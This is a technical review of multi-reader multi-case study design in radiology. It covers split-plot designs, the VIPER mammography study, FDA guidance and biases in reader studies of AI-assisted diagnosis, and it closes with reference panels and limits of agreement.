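With ten readers per test and 135 cases, the standard error is about 0.025 and power is about 50 percent. Adding cases without adding readers could raise power only to about 72 percent. Doubling the noncentrality parameter reproduces the published power of 80.1 percent, so the program may be using all 20 readers in the formula instead of the ten who read each test. By this formula, 80 percent power with 135 cases would require about 30 readers per test and about 8,000 readings in total.

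This drawback sometimes affects only part of a study. In *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI*, four readers interpreted the same cases as ordinary mammograms and as contrast-enhanced ones, which is a fully crossed comparison. Four other readers interpreted the MRI scans, so the comparison with MRI also depends on whether the two groups were equally skilled.

### What splitting into groups saves

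Radiology papers about saving reading time usually mean the grouped design when they speak of a *split-plot* study. Gallas gives a short formula for its precision. If *J* readers form *G* equal groups and each reader judges a fixed number of cases, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{V_R}{J} + \frac{V_C}{G}$$

*V_C* is the uncertainty from the chance that a group's cases suit one test, and it equals 2(Cov2 − Cov3). Every group has new cases, so *V_C*'s contribution shrinks as the number of groups grows. *V_R* covers everything that averages out over readers, such as differences in their gains. Suppose 12 readers like Van Dyke's each judge 114 cases under both tests. Splitting the readers into four groups lowers the standard error from 0.017 to 0.012 but requires 456 patients instead of 114.

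Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018) proved in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* that the grouped design can be more precise than the fully crossed one with the same numbers of readers and readings, or reach the same power with fewer readings. Either way, it needs more patients with a verified diagnosis.

Investigators can estimate this trade in advance. In *Reducing the Number of Reader Interpretations in MRMC Studies*, Obuchowski (2009) started from a fully crossed study with 20 readers and 200 cases, which takes 8,000 readings, and calculated what a grouped study would need for the same power. The first column gives Cov2 − Cov3 as a share of the error variance.

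| (Cov2 − Cov3)/σ²_ε | Two groups: readings | Two groups: cases | Three groups: readings | Three groups: cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,880 | 344 | 6,480 | 486 |
| 0.05 | 5,280 | 264 | 4,400 | 330 |
| 0.10 | 4,720 | 236 | 3,600 | 270 |

In the middle row, with a correlation of 0.48 between one reader's errors under the two tests, the case-related part of the variance is proportional to 0.52 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.47 if all 20 readers share their cases. With two groups of ten readers, each with its own cases, it is proportional to 0.52 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.97. Each reader therefore needs to judge only 0.97/1.47 = 66 percent as many cases, or 132 instead of 200. The two groups together need 264 cases, 64 more than if all readers shared them.

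Whether splitting the cases is worthwhile depends on how much a verified case costs. In the middle row, two groups save 2,720 readings for 64 extra cases, or about 42 readings per extra case, compared with only about eight in the top row. The 20 published comparisons that Hillis and Schartz used as a guide had values no higher than 0.014, so splitting might save little for many investigators. Van Dyke's value of 0.131 would make it very attractive. Obuchowski recommends the design mainly for conditions that aren't rare and for patients who would have the definitive test anyway.

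Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis (2012) compared several designs in *Multi-reader ROC Studies with Split-plot Designs*. They defined a design's efficiency as the variance of a two-group study divided by the variance of that design, so a higher number is better.

| Design | Readers | Patients | Total readings | Readings per reader | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 6 | 120 | 720 | 120 | 1.00 |
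| Three groups | 9 | 120 | 720 | 80 | 1.20 |
| Four groups | 12 | 120 | 720 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Fully crossed, fewer patients | 6 | 60 | 720 | 120 | 0.83 |
| Fully crossed, all patients | 6 | 120 | 1,440 | 240 | 1.16 |
| Readers divided between tests | 12 | 120 | 1,440 | 120 | 0.90 |

With six readers and 120 patients, doubling the readings from 720 to 1,440 raises efficiency by only 16 percent. A design with four groups raises it more with half the readings, but needs twice as many readers.

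The bottom row probably understates the loss of precision from dividing the readers. According to Gallas, the simulated readers had a variance of 0.011 in general skill and 0.030 in their response to the test, whereas Van Dyke's radiologists differed mostly in general skill.

The significance test needs little change. The multiplier of Cov2 − Cov3 in the denominator of the Obuchowski–Rockette F ratio changes from the total number of readers to the number in each group. The test-by-reader mean square measures differences among readers within the same group, which reduces the degrees of freedom. For 20 readers in four groups, the minimum falls from 19 to 16. Obuchowski and colleagues simulated this test, a closely related version and Gallas's method. All three had false-positive rates close to or slightly below 5 percent, and their power was nearly identical.

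Dividing readers and patients into groups also lets a study evaluate several products at once. Obuchowski and colleagues describe a layout for four computer-aided detection systems, with four groups of nine readers and four groups of 50 patients. Every reader judges every patient both without help and with one of the systems. Each reader group uses a different system for each patient group, and no two reader groups use the same system on the same patient group.

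### The VIPER mammography study

FDA researchers ran the largest demonstration of the grouped design to find out whether laboratory reader studies could replace large clinical trials such as the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial. That trial enrolled 49,528 women to compare digital with film mammography. For women with dense breasts, it found an AUC of 0.78 for digital images and 0.68 for film. In the FDA project, called VIPER (Validation of Imaging Premarket Evaluation and Regulation), Gallas, Chen and colleagues had radiologists reread images of such women from the trial (*Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, 2019).

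The original plan included a fully crossed study in which 20 radiologists would read images of 100 women with cancer and 400 without. According to *VIPER Supplementary Materials*, the predicted standard error of the AUC difference was 0.021. Splitting the women equally among four groups of five radiologists would raise it only to 0.024 and save about 75 percent of the reading time. The increase is small because about 70 percent of the predicted variance in the crossed study came from which 100 cancers were in the sample. That part stays the same whether five or 20 radiologists read each cancer. Splitting increases only the variance from interactions.

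The researchers used the savings to run five sub-studies instead of two. Each had 20 radiologists in four groups. Because it was difficult to find enough radiologists, one person could join several sub-studies if the cases did not overlap. In all, 43 people filled the 100 places. In one session, each radiologist read half of their cases on film and half in digital form. They read each case in the other format at least 27 days later, to let memories fade.

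The sub-studies differed in how common cancer was and in which healthy women they included. Three "screening" sub-studies used mostly women whose mammograms had looked normal in the trial. In two "challenge" sub-studies, nearly all the healthy women had mammograms that led a trial radiologist to ask for further tests.

The sub-study with the fewest cancers needed 160 healthy women for each reader, so four separate groups would have required 640, more than were available. The researchers let the groups overlap, which reduced the total to 320. This hardly affected precision, because the standard error depended mainly on the numbers of readers and cancers.

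The radiologists first decided whether to recall each woman for more tests, then scored that decision on a 101-point scale. The table shows their average results, with digital before film in each pair. The last row gives the original trial's results for women with dense breasts.

| Study | Women with cancer | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, low | 10.6% | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.61 / 0.59 |
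| Screening, medium | 26.6% | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.59 / 0.57 |
| Screening, high | 45.6% | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.55 |
| Challenge, medium | 26.1% | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.41 / 0.41 |
| Challenge, high | 45.2% | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.36 / 0.36 |
| Original trial | 0.8% | 0.78 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.90 |

Prevalence, the share of women with cancer, had little effect on the AUC, which changed by at most 0.02 within either kind of sub-study. But as cancer became more common, the radiologists recalled more women, so sensitivity rose and specificity fell. Sensitivity and specificity from a study with many added cancers are therefore a poor guide to their values in a clinic. The researchers had described the mix of cases to the radiologists beforehand, which may explain part of the shift.

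The choice of healthy women affected the AUC more. At similar prevalence, the AUC was 0.05 to 0.08 lower in the challenge sub-studies, because suspicious-looking healthy women are harder to tell apart from women with cancer. The difference between the formats changed less. Film had the higher AUC in all five sub-studies, by 0.005 to 0.047, but none of the differences was significant at the 1 percent level the researchers set to allow for five tests. Gallas and colleagues call the AUC difference robust to changes in the study population. But each difference had a standard error of around 0.02, so a shift of a few hundredths could easily have gone unnoticed.

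VIPER did not reproduce the trial's large advantage for digital images. Gallas and colleagues attribute this to differences in statistical analysis and image processing. The trial pooled the scores of all its radiologists, while VIPER lacked the original image-processing software and used uncalibrated monitors. But film was also ahead in six of the eight data sets that *VIPER Supplementary Materials* lists from earlier, smaller reader studies of the trial's images. VIPER therefore supports the efficiency of the grouped design more strongly than it supports using laboratory studies to predict trial results.

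Gallas compared the low-prevalence sub-study with a fully crossed design using the same 308 healthy women. The grouped design saved reading time by halving the number of readings, from 6,160 to 3,080, and the standard error of specificity was almost the same (0.040 against 0.039). For sensitivity, the grouped design was more precise, with a standard error of 0.038 against 0.056, because its readers covered 80 cancers between them instead of all reading the same 30.

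Cases can be split too finely among readers. Gallas recommends at least three readers per case, so that the investigator can estimate how much readers differ, and at least 20 diseased and 20 healthy cases per reader, so that each reader's AUC is meaningful. The low-prevalence sub-study fell just short of the minimum for diseased cases, with an average of 18 cancers per reader. Gallas and colleagues also advise giving every reader a similar number of cases. When workloads are unequal, the result depends on how readers are weighted, and differences between readers add more uncertainty.

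## Reader studies of AI assistance and their biases

Many AI tools for radiology mark a suspicious spot or give a score, and the radiologist decides what to make of it. A radiologist may dismiss a correct mark or accept a wrong one, so the software's accuracy alone doesn't show how well radiologists will do with it. To measure that, investigators have the same radiologists judge the same cases with and without the software. Reading with the software and reading without it are then the two tests being compared, and the usual multi-reader multi-case analyses apply.

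Petrick and colleagues write that the FDA generally requires software to be tested with its users when a clinician has to interpret the output. They distinguish this from asking doctors whether they like the product, since doctors may like software that doesn't make them more accurate.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA discussed such software at public radiology panel meetings in 2008 and 2009, and issued guidance in 2012. The current version, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers software that points out possible abnormalities, but not software that diagnoses them or moves urgent cases up the queue. The FDA lists the guidance as final, but its recommendations are not binding. For some products, however, including aids for reading mammograms and for finding lung nodules on X-rays, US regulations require the manufacturer to show that the device improves readers' performance. Manufacturers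 typically do this with a multi-reader study.

The guidance generally favours a comparison with radiologists who read without the software. It asks manufacturers to choose readers who resemble the eventual users, to fix the measures and statistical analysis in advance, and to report confidence intervals that reflect variability among readers and cases. It recommends a measure based on the ROC curve as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. Sensitivity and specificity should be based on readers' explicit decisions, such as whether to call the patient back, rather than on a cut-off the analyst later applies to their ratings.

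The FDA discourages testing several versions of a program on the same cases, because the program can end up tuned to them. It asks anyone who does reuse cases to hide them from the development team, limit how often each one appears and recruit new readers each time. Manufacturers may add extra diseased cases or unusually difficult ones, because a trial in ordinary practice could need too many patients when the disease is rare. But the FDA advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them.

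### Reading in sequence or crossing over

In the *sequential* design, the radiologist judges a case alone, sees the AI's output immediately afterwards and may revise the judgment. In the *crossover* design, the radiologist judges every case twice, in sessions separated by a washout period. The AI's output is visible for a random half of the cases in the first session and for the other half in the second. Some investigators hold two sessions without crossing the cases over, so readers judge every case alone in the first session and with AI in the second.

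| Design | What the study may mistake for an effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Sequential | The extra time spent on each case, or a careless first reading |
| Two sessions, AI always second | Memory, practice and anything else that changed between sessions |
| Crossover | What readers remember of the AI's output |

The FDA links the choice between a sequential and a crossover design to how doctors will use the product. The sequential design suits software that doctors consult only after forming their own opinion, and the crossover design suits software that is visible from the start.

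The main advantage of the sequential design is precision. Two readings a minute apart differ less than two readings a month apart, because the reader's judgment has had less time to change. This similarity raises Cov1 in the Obuchowski–Rockette model, the covariance of one reader's errors under the two tests. The corresponding correlation in Van Dyke's data was 0.43. If it rose to 0.8 and nothing else changed, the standard error of the AUC difference would fall from 0.021 to 0.018.

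When readers judge each case first without the AI and then with it, the aided judgment always benefits from a second look. If doctors will use the software that way, the second look is part of the product's benefit, but researchers can't tell from the study whether a second look without the software would have helped as much. Readers may also report too little the first time because they know they will get another chance. The FDA suggests showing each reader the AI's output for only a random subset of cases, and revealing which ones only after the reader has committed to a first judgment.

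A crossover design can cancel the effect of reading order. Suppose the AI raises the figure of merit by *d*, and judging a case a second time raises it by *s*, through memory or practice. If the AI always comes second, the study estimates *d* + *s*. A crossover estimates *d* + *s* from half the cases and *d* − *s* from the other half, where the AI comes first, and these average to *d*.

The cancellation is incomplete if readers remember the AI's output. A radiologist who saw the software mark a nodule in the first session may find that nodule unaided in the second. If this memory raises the unaided score by a further *m*, the cases read with AI first give a difference of *d* − *s* − *m*, and the average over both halves becomes *d* − *m*/2. The crossover then understates the benefit, whereas the fixed order overstates it if *s* is positive. Using only the first session of a crossover avoids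 both problems because no reader has seen the cases before, but it is less precise because it compares different cases with and without AI.

### What investigators do in practice

Two reviews describe practice about a decade apart. In *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (2014), Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues examined 51 studies covering all kinds of imaging. They found these studies through citations of the main methodological papers, so practice may have been worse in studies that did not cite those papers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (November 2025), Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed 34 studies that compared radiologists with and without AI.

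| | Dendumrongsup and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 51 | 34 |
| Median number of readers | 6 | 5.5 |
| Median number of cases | 48 diseased, 38 healthy | 159.5 in total |
| Studies with no interval between readings | 17 | 4 |
| Studies with an unclear interval | 8 | 4 |
| Usual length of the interval | 3 hours to 2 months, median 4 weeks | 1 week to 6 months |

The number of readers hardly changed. Hillis and Schartz calculated from Van Dyke's data that a study with six readers needs 170 cases for 80 percent power to detect an AUC gain of 0.05, the average gain in the 2014 review. The typical AI study is slightly smaller. Dendumrongsup and colleagues found that when a gain was not significant, investigators blamed the study's size, not the test.

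Washouts became more common, but the order of the tests remained a weakness. In the 2014 review, only 20 of the 51 studies varied the order, 17 kept it fixed and 14 left it unclear. Zhao and colleagues had some concern about bias in 13 of the 34 studies they reviewed and high concern in another four, mainly because of the order of the readings. One study in their review waited only two to six hours before the second reading.

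Zhao and colleagues could pool sensitivity and specificity for 23 studies.

| | Without AI (95% interval) | With AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.67 (0.58–0.74) | 0.79 (0.71–0.88) |
| Specificity | 0.82 (0.75–0.88) | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) |

Zhao and colleagues call the overall difference not statistically significant, which is probably too cautious. The confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap, but they were calculated separately, as if different radiologists had read different cases. Most of the variation between studies comes from factors that affect both conditions, such as the difficulty of the cancer, and would largely cancel out in an analysis of each study's gain. Zhao and colleagues couldn't do that analysis because only two of the 34 studies published a confidence interval for the difference.

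The gains were also larger for less experienced readers. In the studies that allowed a comparison, AI raised sensitivity from 0.62 to 0.77 for radiologists with less than five years of experience, and from 0.77 to 0.85 for those with at least ten. This difference adds test-by-reader variance, so a panel that mixes trainees and specialists may need to be larger than one drawn from a single group.

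### A fixed order and a crossover

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, tested a commercial program that draws a box around a breast lesion and scores it from −100 (definitely benign) to +100 (definitely malignant). Six radiologists judged examinations of 258 patients, half of whom had cancer. They read the cases without the program in the first session and with it in the second, two weeks later and in a new order. For each case, they decided whether to recall the patient, marked the lesion with a box and scored it on the program's scale.

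| | Alone | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.953 | 0.002 |
| Sensitivity | 94.2% | 96.3% | 0.243 |
| Specificity | 64.0% | 71.6% | 0.069 |
| Median time per case | 6.0 seconds | 3.0 seconds | <0.001 |

The investigators analyzed the AUC with the Obuchowski–Rockette method, treating both readers and cases as random. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain in AUC runs from 0.013 to 0.050, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in which radiologists and patients were chosen.

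The design does not rule out other biases. The washout period was half the FDA's minimum, and the radiologists always used the AI in the second session. In that session, they also started from the program's box and score, which they could adjust. Whenever a radiologist left the score unchanged, the AUC reflected the program's ranking rather than the radiologist's. Reading time included drawing the box, so some of the time saved may have been drawing time.

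The recall decisions are less vulnerable to this problem because the radiologists had to make them themselves. Overall accuracy rose from 79.1 to 83.9 percent (p = 0.061). This suggests a real benefit, but some or all of the rise could be an effect of the second session. Some of the investigators work for the program's manufacturer.

*Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* used a true crossover to test software for detecting blocked arteries in the brain. Twenty-one British clinicians each read 20 cases twice, at least two weeks apart. They saw the software's output for half the cases in the first round, chosen at random for each clinician, and for the other half in the second. The AUC was 0.79 without the software and 0.92 with it. Changes in individual clinicians' accuracy ranged from a 10 percent loss to a 44 percent gain.

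The crossover protects this result from practice effects better than the ultrasound study's design did, but not completely, because nine of the 21 clinicians did only the first session. The study also had only ten patients with a blockage, and its scoring favoured the software. Clinicians could answer that they needed a second opinion, which the investigators counted as a mistake, and they did so for 12 percent of cases without the software but only 6 percent with it. When the investigators dropped these answers, the AUC was 0.88 without the software and 0.96 with it, a gain of 0.08 instead of 0.13. Neither figure is ideal, because asking for help can be the right decision, and dropping those answers removes the readings that clinicians found hardest.

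### Do readers remember the cases?

The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions and asks for supporting data from anyone who chooses a different interval. Very little research exists to support a specific interval. In *Systematic review*, Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011) searched 11,247 abstracts for studies of how research conditions affect the reading of medical images. They found 12, only one of them specifically about memory.

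In that study, eight radiologists read a set of mammograms, some of which they had reported in their clinics 14 to 36 months earlier. Seven of them remembered none. The eighth recognised one mammogram and then reported it incorrectly. On average, the radiologists performed about equally well on mammograms they had and had not seen before. Another study checked for an effect of memory after two weeks and found none, but it was not designed to answer that question and had too little statistical power to do so.

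Boone and colleagues found no evidence of recall bias, but they also found no study that varied the length of the washout. A test after more than a year is weak evidence about recall after two or four weeks. Radiologists also see thousands of similar mammograms, and they may remember a rare tumour much more easily. The review excluded computer-aided detection, so it has no evidence on whether readers remember an AI's marks.

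Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis without seven studies that had no washout or didn't report the order of the tests. In the remaining 16, sensitivity rose from 0.61 without AI to 0.74 with it, and specificity rose from 0.81 to 0.87. These gains are as large as those in the full set, so short-term memory probably doesn't explain the benefit of AI. But in many of the remaining studies, readers still did the AI-assisted reading second, and a washout doesn't make them forget what they have learned about the task.

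### Laboratory behaviour and enriched case sets

The three studies in Boone and colleagues' review that compared research and clinical settings found that radiologists and other specialists were more accurate in the clinic, where they had more information about the patient. Boone and colleagues also suggest that readers in a study may take less care because they know no patient depends on their answers, or may be tired because they do research readings outside normal working hours.

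Laboratory studies may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because a tired reader who lacks the patient's history has more to gain from it than the same reader at work. If the laboratory lowered accuracy equally with and without AI, the effect would cancel in the comparison. Petrick and colleagues defend laboratory studies on similar grounds, since the studies are meant to isolate the software's contribution and not to measure how well doctors perform in practice.

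The mix of cases is also artificial. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, an average of 49 percent of cases had cancer. Boone and colleagues describe an experiment in which raising the share of patients with blood clots in the lungs from 20 to 60 percent increased readers' sensitivity from 60 to 75 percent. In another, raising the share of abnormal chest X-rays from 2 to 28 percent had no significant effect on the AUC. In VIPER, sensitivity and specificity also shifted substantially with the mix of cases, but the AUC changed little.

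Investigators disagree about whether to tell readers what proportion of cases are cancers. Kwon and colleagues told their radiologists that about half the cases were malignant. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the Singapore study with 17 readers, used the same proportion but didn't disclose it to them. Without AI, its three groups of radiologists had sensitivities of 55 to 69 percent and specificities of 95 to 97 percent, while Kwon's ultrasound readers had a sensitivity of 94 percent and a specificity of 64 percent. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the results differ in the direction one would predict if readers adjust their threshold to the amount of cancer they expect.

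Enrichment also changes how often the AI's marks are correct. Suppose a program marks 90 percent of cancers and 10 percent of healthy cases. In a study where half the patients have cancer, nine out of ten marked cases are cancers. In a screening clinic where one woman in a hundred has cancer, only about one in twelve is. Readers who learn to trust the marks in the study would be wrong to trust them as much in the clinic, where frequent false alarms may lead readers to ignore the marks.

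Difficult cases can exaggerate the benefit further. Zhao and colleagues describe a study of oesophageal cancer in which the hospital's radiologists had originally missed all 52 cancers. Without AI, the study's readers performed far worse than those in the other studies, but with AI their results were within the normal range. The FDA warns that selecting hard cases can inflate the software's effect, but still encourages it because it shows how the software performs in important subgroups and requires fewer cases.

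### Trusting the AI too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when one's own judgment would have been better. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which investigators showed radiologists deliberately false AI results. Some radiologists then misjudged cases they had judged correctly without AI. Other misleading information can sway readers too. Boone and colleagues' review includes a study in which 129 doctors at a conference, unaware that they were taking part in research, saw two identical endoscopy cases with misleading information about the patients. Only 23 percent gave the same diagnosis both times.

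An average gain can hide this kind of harm. Suppose a reader is right in 80 percent of cases when working alone. With AI, the reader is right in 90 percent of the cases the AI gets right and 60 percent of those it gets wrong. If the AI is right nine times out of ten, the reader's accuracy with AI is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.87, an improvement of seven percentage points. If the AI is right only two times out of three, perhaps because a hospital has an unfamiliar scanner, the improvement disappears. Investigators could reveal the problem by reporting results separately for the cases the AI got wrong, though a typical study may have few of them.

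The Singapore study suggests the opposite failing, because residents made little use of an AI that ranked the cases better than they did. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.93. Junior residents who used it reached 0.86, only 0.008 higher than without it (p = 0.38), and senior residents gained 0.027 (p = 0.13). The paper nevertheless concludes that AI "significantly improved diagnostic performance". Residents' sensitivity and accuracy did improve significantly, but the AUC was the study's main measure. None of the radiologists had read mammograms with AI before. The AI sessions always came second, after a month's washout, so practice may account for some of the gains.

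## Reader studies without a known right answer

The AUC, sensitivity and specificity all need a reference standard, but for many judgments no biopsy or comparable test can supply one. Often the only way to decide whether a chest X-ray shows fluid in the lungs is to ask more radiologists. An investigator can then combine several experts' opinions into a reference standard, or measure how closely readers and tests agree instead of measuring accuracy.

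### Building a reference from a panel

A panel often has three experts, and the majority decides. If each expert is right in 80 percent of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90 percent, of cases. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right in only 80 percent. Panel members can also discuss the cases they disagree on, a process called *adjudication*.

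*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compares the answers of two panels reading the same images. Nine US board-certified radiologists, split into groups of four and five, looked for six findings in 1,100 chest X-rays from India. Three radiologists drawn at random from each group first judged each image alone, then discussed their disagreements in written comments without knowing who their colleagues were. After two rounds, a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. Because the two panels never communicated, the agreement between them shows how much the answer depends on who sits on the panel.

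The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. The correction for chance matters because most X-rays lack any given finding. Two panels that each called a random 10 percent of images positive would agree on 82 percent of all images.

| Finding | Two individuals | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, one "yes" is enough | Two panels, after discussion |
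|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Majority voting improved on individuals for all six findings, but the best procedure depended on why the radiologists disagreed. A fracture is easy to overlook and hard to dispute once someone has pointed it out, so accepting a single radiologist's sighting worked as well as discussion. Disagreements about fluid in the lungs were mostly about what counts as normal, and discussion helped. For nodules, discussion reduced agreement between the panels. One panel hedged more often instead of ruling a nodule out, and Duggan and colleagues counted a hedge as positive.

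Two rounds resolved 88 percent of the disagreements within panels, but panels may still disagree with each other. In one X-ray, some radiologists on each panel saw a collapsed lung and others did not. After discussion, the two panels reached opposite conclusions. For every finding except fractures, one panel's final answers also included 25 to 66 positive images that the other's did not. An AI program scored against that panel could appear to miss dozens of findings that the other panel did not count. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to check who was right, so a higher alpha means only that the answer is more reproducible.

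### Why the readers should not be the panel

Using a study's own readers as the reference panel, as an investigator short of experts might do, inflates their measured accuracy. Suppose three readers flip coins instead of looking at the images, and the majority answer becomes the reference standard. A reader differs from the majority only when both of the others give the opposite answer, which happens a quarter of the time, so each reader appears to be 75 percent accurate with no skill. With five readers, the figure is still 69 percent.

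Scoring readers against a majority vote that includes their own votes can favour one test over another. If the votes come from readings under test A, three readers who flip coins will score on average 75 percent under A and 50 percent under B. Scoring each reader against only the other readers' votes removes the credit for agreeing with oneself, but it doesn't remove errors that the readers share.

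Outside experts avoid the first problem but have their own habits of judgment. Onega and colleagues point out that when experts decide which mammograms justify recalling a patient, the investigator assumes the experts share a threshold, with little evidence that they do. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, cites a breast-pathology study in which an AI's measured accuracy depended heavily on who was on the reference panel.

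Errors in the reference can bias the result in either direction. Suppose an AI and the panel used as the reference are each right in 90 percent of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of cases, so the AI's measured accuracy is too low. If they are wrong on the same cases, they always agree, and the AI's measured accuracy is 100 percent.

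### Limits of agreement

Some judgments are numbers, such as the density of immune cells in a tumour, which pathologists estimate on a scale from 0 to 100. Investigators can compare these numbers without a reference standard. They usually use the *limits of agreement*, which the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman popularised in 1986. The limits are the mean difference between two measurements of the same case, plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, and they should contain about 95 percent of the differences. A confidence interval for the mean difference narrows as the study grows, but the limits do not, because they describe individual measurements. This makes them useful when a patient's treatment depends on one pathologist's score.

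Wen and Gallas (2021), in *Three-way Mixed Effect ANOVA to Estimate MRMC Limits of Agreement*, extended the method to studies with several readers. They apply the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz three-way model to the raw scores and include the three-way interaction in the error term. Two measurements of a case may come from the same reader or different readers, and from the same test or different tests, which gives four comparisons. Terms that both measurements share cancel in their difference, and each remaining term contributes twice its variance, once for each measurement.

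In an example with invented values, pathologists score immune-cell density under a microscope and on a screen, and the screen scores average 1 point higher. The variances are 16 for readers (σ²_R), 20 for reader by case (σ²_RC), 2 for test by reader (σ²_τR), 4 for test by case (σ²_τC) and 18 for error (σ²_ε).

| The two measurements | Variance of the difference | Value | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
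| Same reader, same test | 2σ²_ε | 36 | −11.8 to 11.8 |
| Different readers, same test | 2(σ²_R + σ²_RC + σ²_τR + σ²_ε) | 112 | −20.7 to 20.7 |
| Same reader, different tests | 2(σ²_τR + σ²_τC + σ²_ε) | 48 | −12.6 to 14.6 |
| Different readers, different tests | 2(σ²_R + σ²_RC + σ²_τR + σ²_τC + σ²_ε) | 120 | −20.5 to 22.5 |

The case variance is missing from every row because both measurements are of the same case. Estimating the top row requires pathologists to score some cases twice under the same test.

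Changing the pathologist matters much more here than changing the test. Two pathologists who both use the microscope already differ by up to about 21 points, and the range hardly widens when one of them reads on a screen instead. On this evidence the two tests are *interchangeable*, meaning that replacing one with the other adds little to the disagreement patients already face when a different pathologist reads their slide.

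That standard is easier to meet when readers are erratic, because their disagreement hides the effect of the test. It can also miss a screen that pushes some pathologists' scores up and others' down, because subtracting the second row's variance from the fourth leaves only 2σ²_τC in the comparison between readers. The same-reader comparison would reveal this problem because it includes σ²_τR without the large differences between readers, so investigators should look at both comparisons.

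Wen and Gallas checked their variance estimates on simulated studies with 3 to 10 readers and 50 to 150 cases. They made some simulated readers more variable than others, although the model assumes equal variability. The average error was mostly within 1 percent of the true variance, and estimates from individual studies became more precise with more readers or cases. The method does not yet provide a significance test or confidence intervals for the limits, so investigators have to judge how similar two sets of limits should be.

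### Pathologists on two platforms

The 2021 method requires every reader to score every case under both tests. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (Wen and Gallas, 2023) adapts it for studies with missing readings. If a strict reader scores most of the difficult cases, the effects of reader and case are hard to separate, and the analyst needs a rule for dividing the variation between them. Wen and Gallas compared three standard rules in simulations with up to 40 percent of readings missing. They recommend Type I, which takes the effects in order and assigns each one the variation that earlier effects left unexplained. It was unbiased, ran fastest and was about 10 percent more precise than Type II in small studies. Type III overestimated the variance of differences between readers.

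With *J* readers, *K* cases and two tests, a conservative limit on the share of readings that can be missing is

$$\frac{(J-1)(K-1)}{2JK}$$

For five readers and 50 cases, this is 39 percent. A study can tolerate more gaps if a reader who skips a case skips it under both tests.

Wen and Gallas then analysed the immune-cell density scores that 25 pathologists had given to 594 regions of breast-cancer tissue on two digital platforms, caMicroscope and PathPresenter.

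| Two pathologists using | Variance of the difference | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| caMicroscope | 201.9 | −27.9 to 27.9 |
| PathPresenter | 132.4 | −22.6 to 22.6 |
| One platform each | 180.0 | −24.9 to 27.7 |

The caMicroscope limits contain the limits across platforms, so Wen and Gallas conclude that the data show no significant effect of the platform. But the PathPresenter limits do not contain them, so this argument depends on which platform is used for comparison. It is fairer to compare the variance across platforms with the average of the caMicroscope and PathPresenter variances, which is 167. The variance across platforms is only 8 percent higher, so the platforms still look interchangeable. But the evidence is weak because the pathologists supplied only 5,604 of the 29,700 possible scores, leaving far more data missing than in any of the simulations.

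Investigators often average the pathologists' scores for each region before comparing platforms. Averaging here gives limits of −14.2 to 15.2, little more than half as wide, because it removes most of the differences between pathologists. Those limits would be relevant to a hospital where a whole panel scored every slide, but would mislead one where each patient gets a single pathologist.

### Yes-or-no judgments

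When yes-or-no judgments have a reference standard, the share of readings that match it is a mean, so the usual multi-reader analyses apply. Statisticians have adapted the Obuchowski–Rockette method to such data and used simulations to check it and to plan noninferiority studies. *MRMCbinary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) provides software for a method, developed with Sowon Jang, that uses conditional logistic regression to compare the sensitivity and specificity of tests. For two tests, it also reports McNemar's test, which compares how many readings changed in each direction and ignores those that stayed the same. Both approaches require a known truth for every case, and if a panel supplies it, the panel's errors affect the results.

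*Assessing observer agreement in studies involving replicated binary observations* (2007) proposes comparing the rate at which two observers disagree with the rate at which one observer disagrees with his own earlier answer. If the rates are about equal, replacing one observer with the other changes the results no more than asking the same observer again. This comparison needs no known right answer, but observers must judge the same cases twice.

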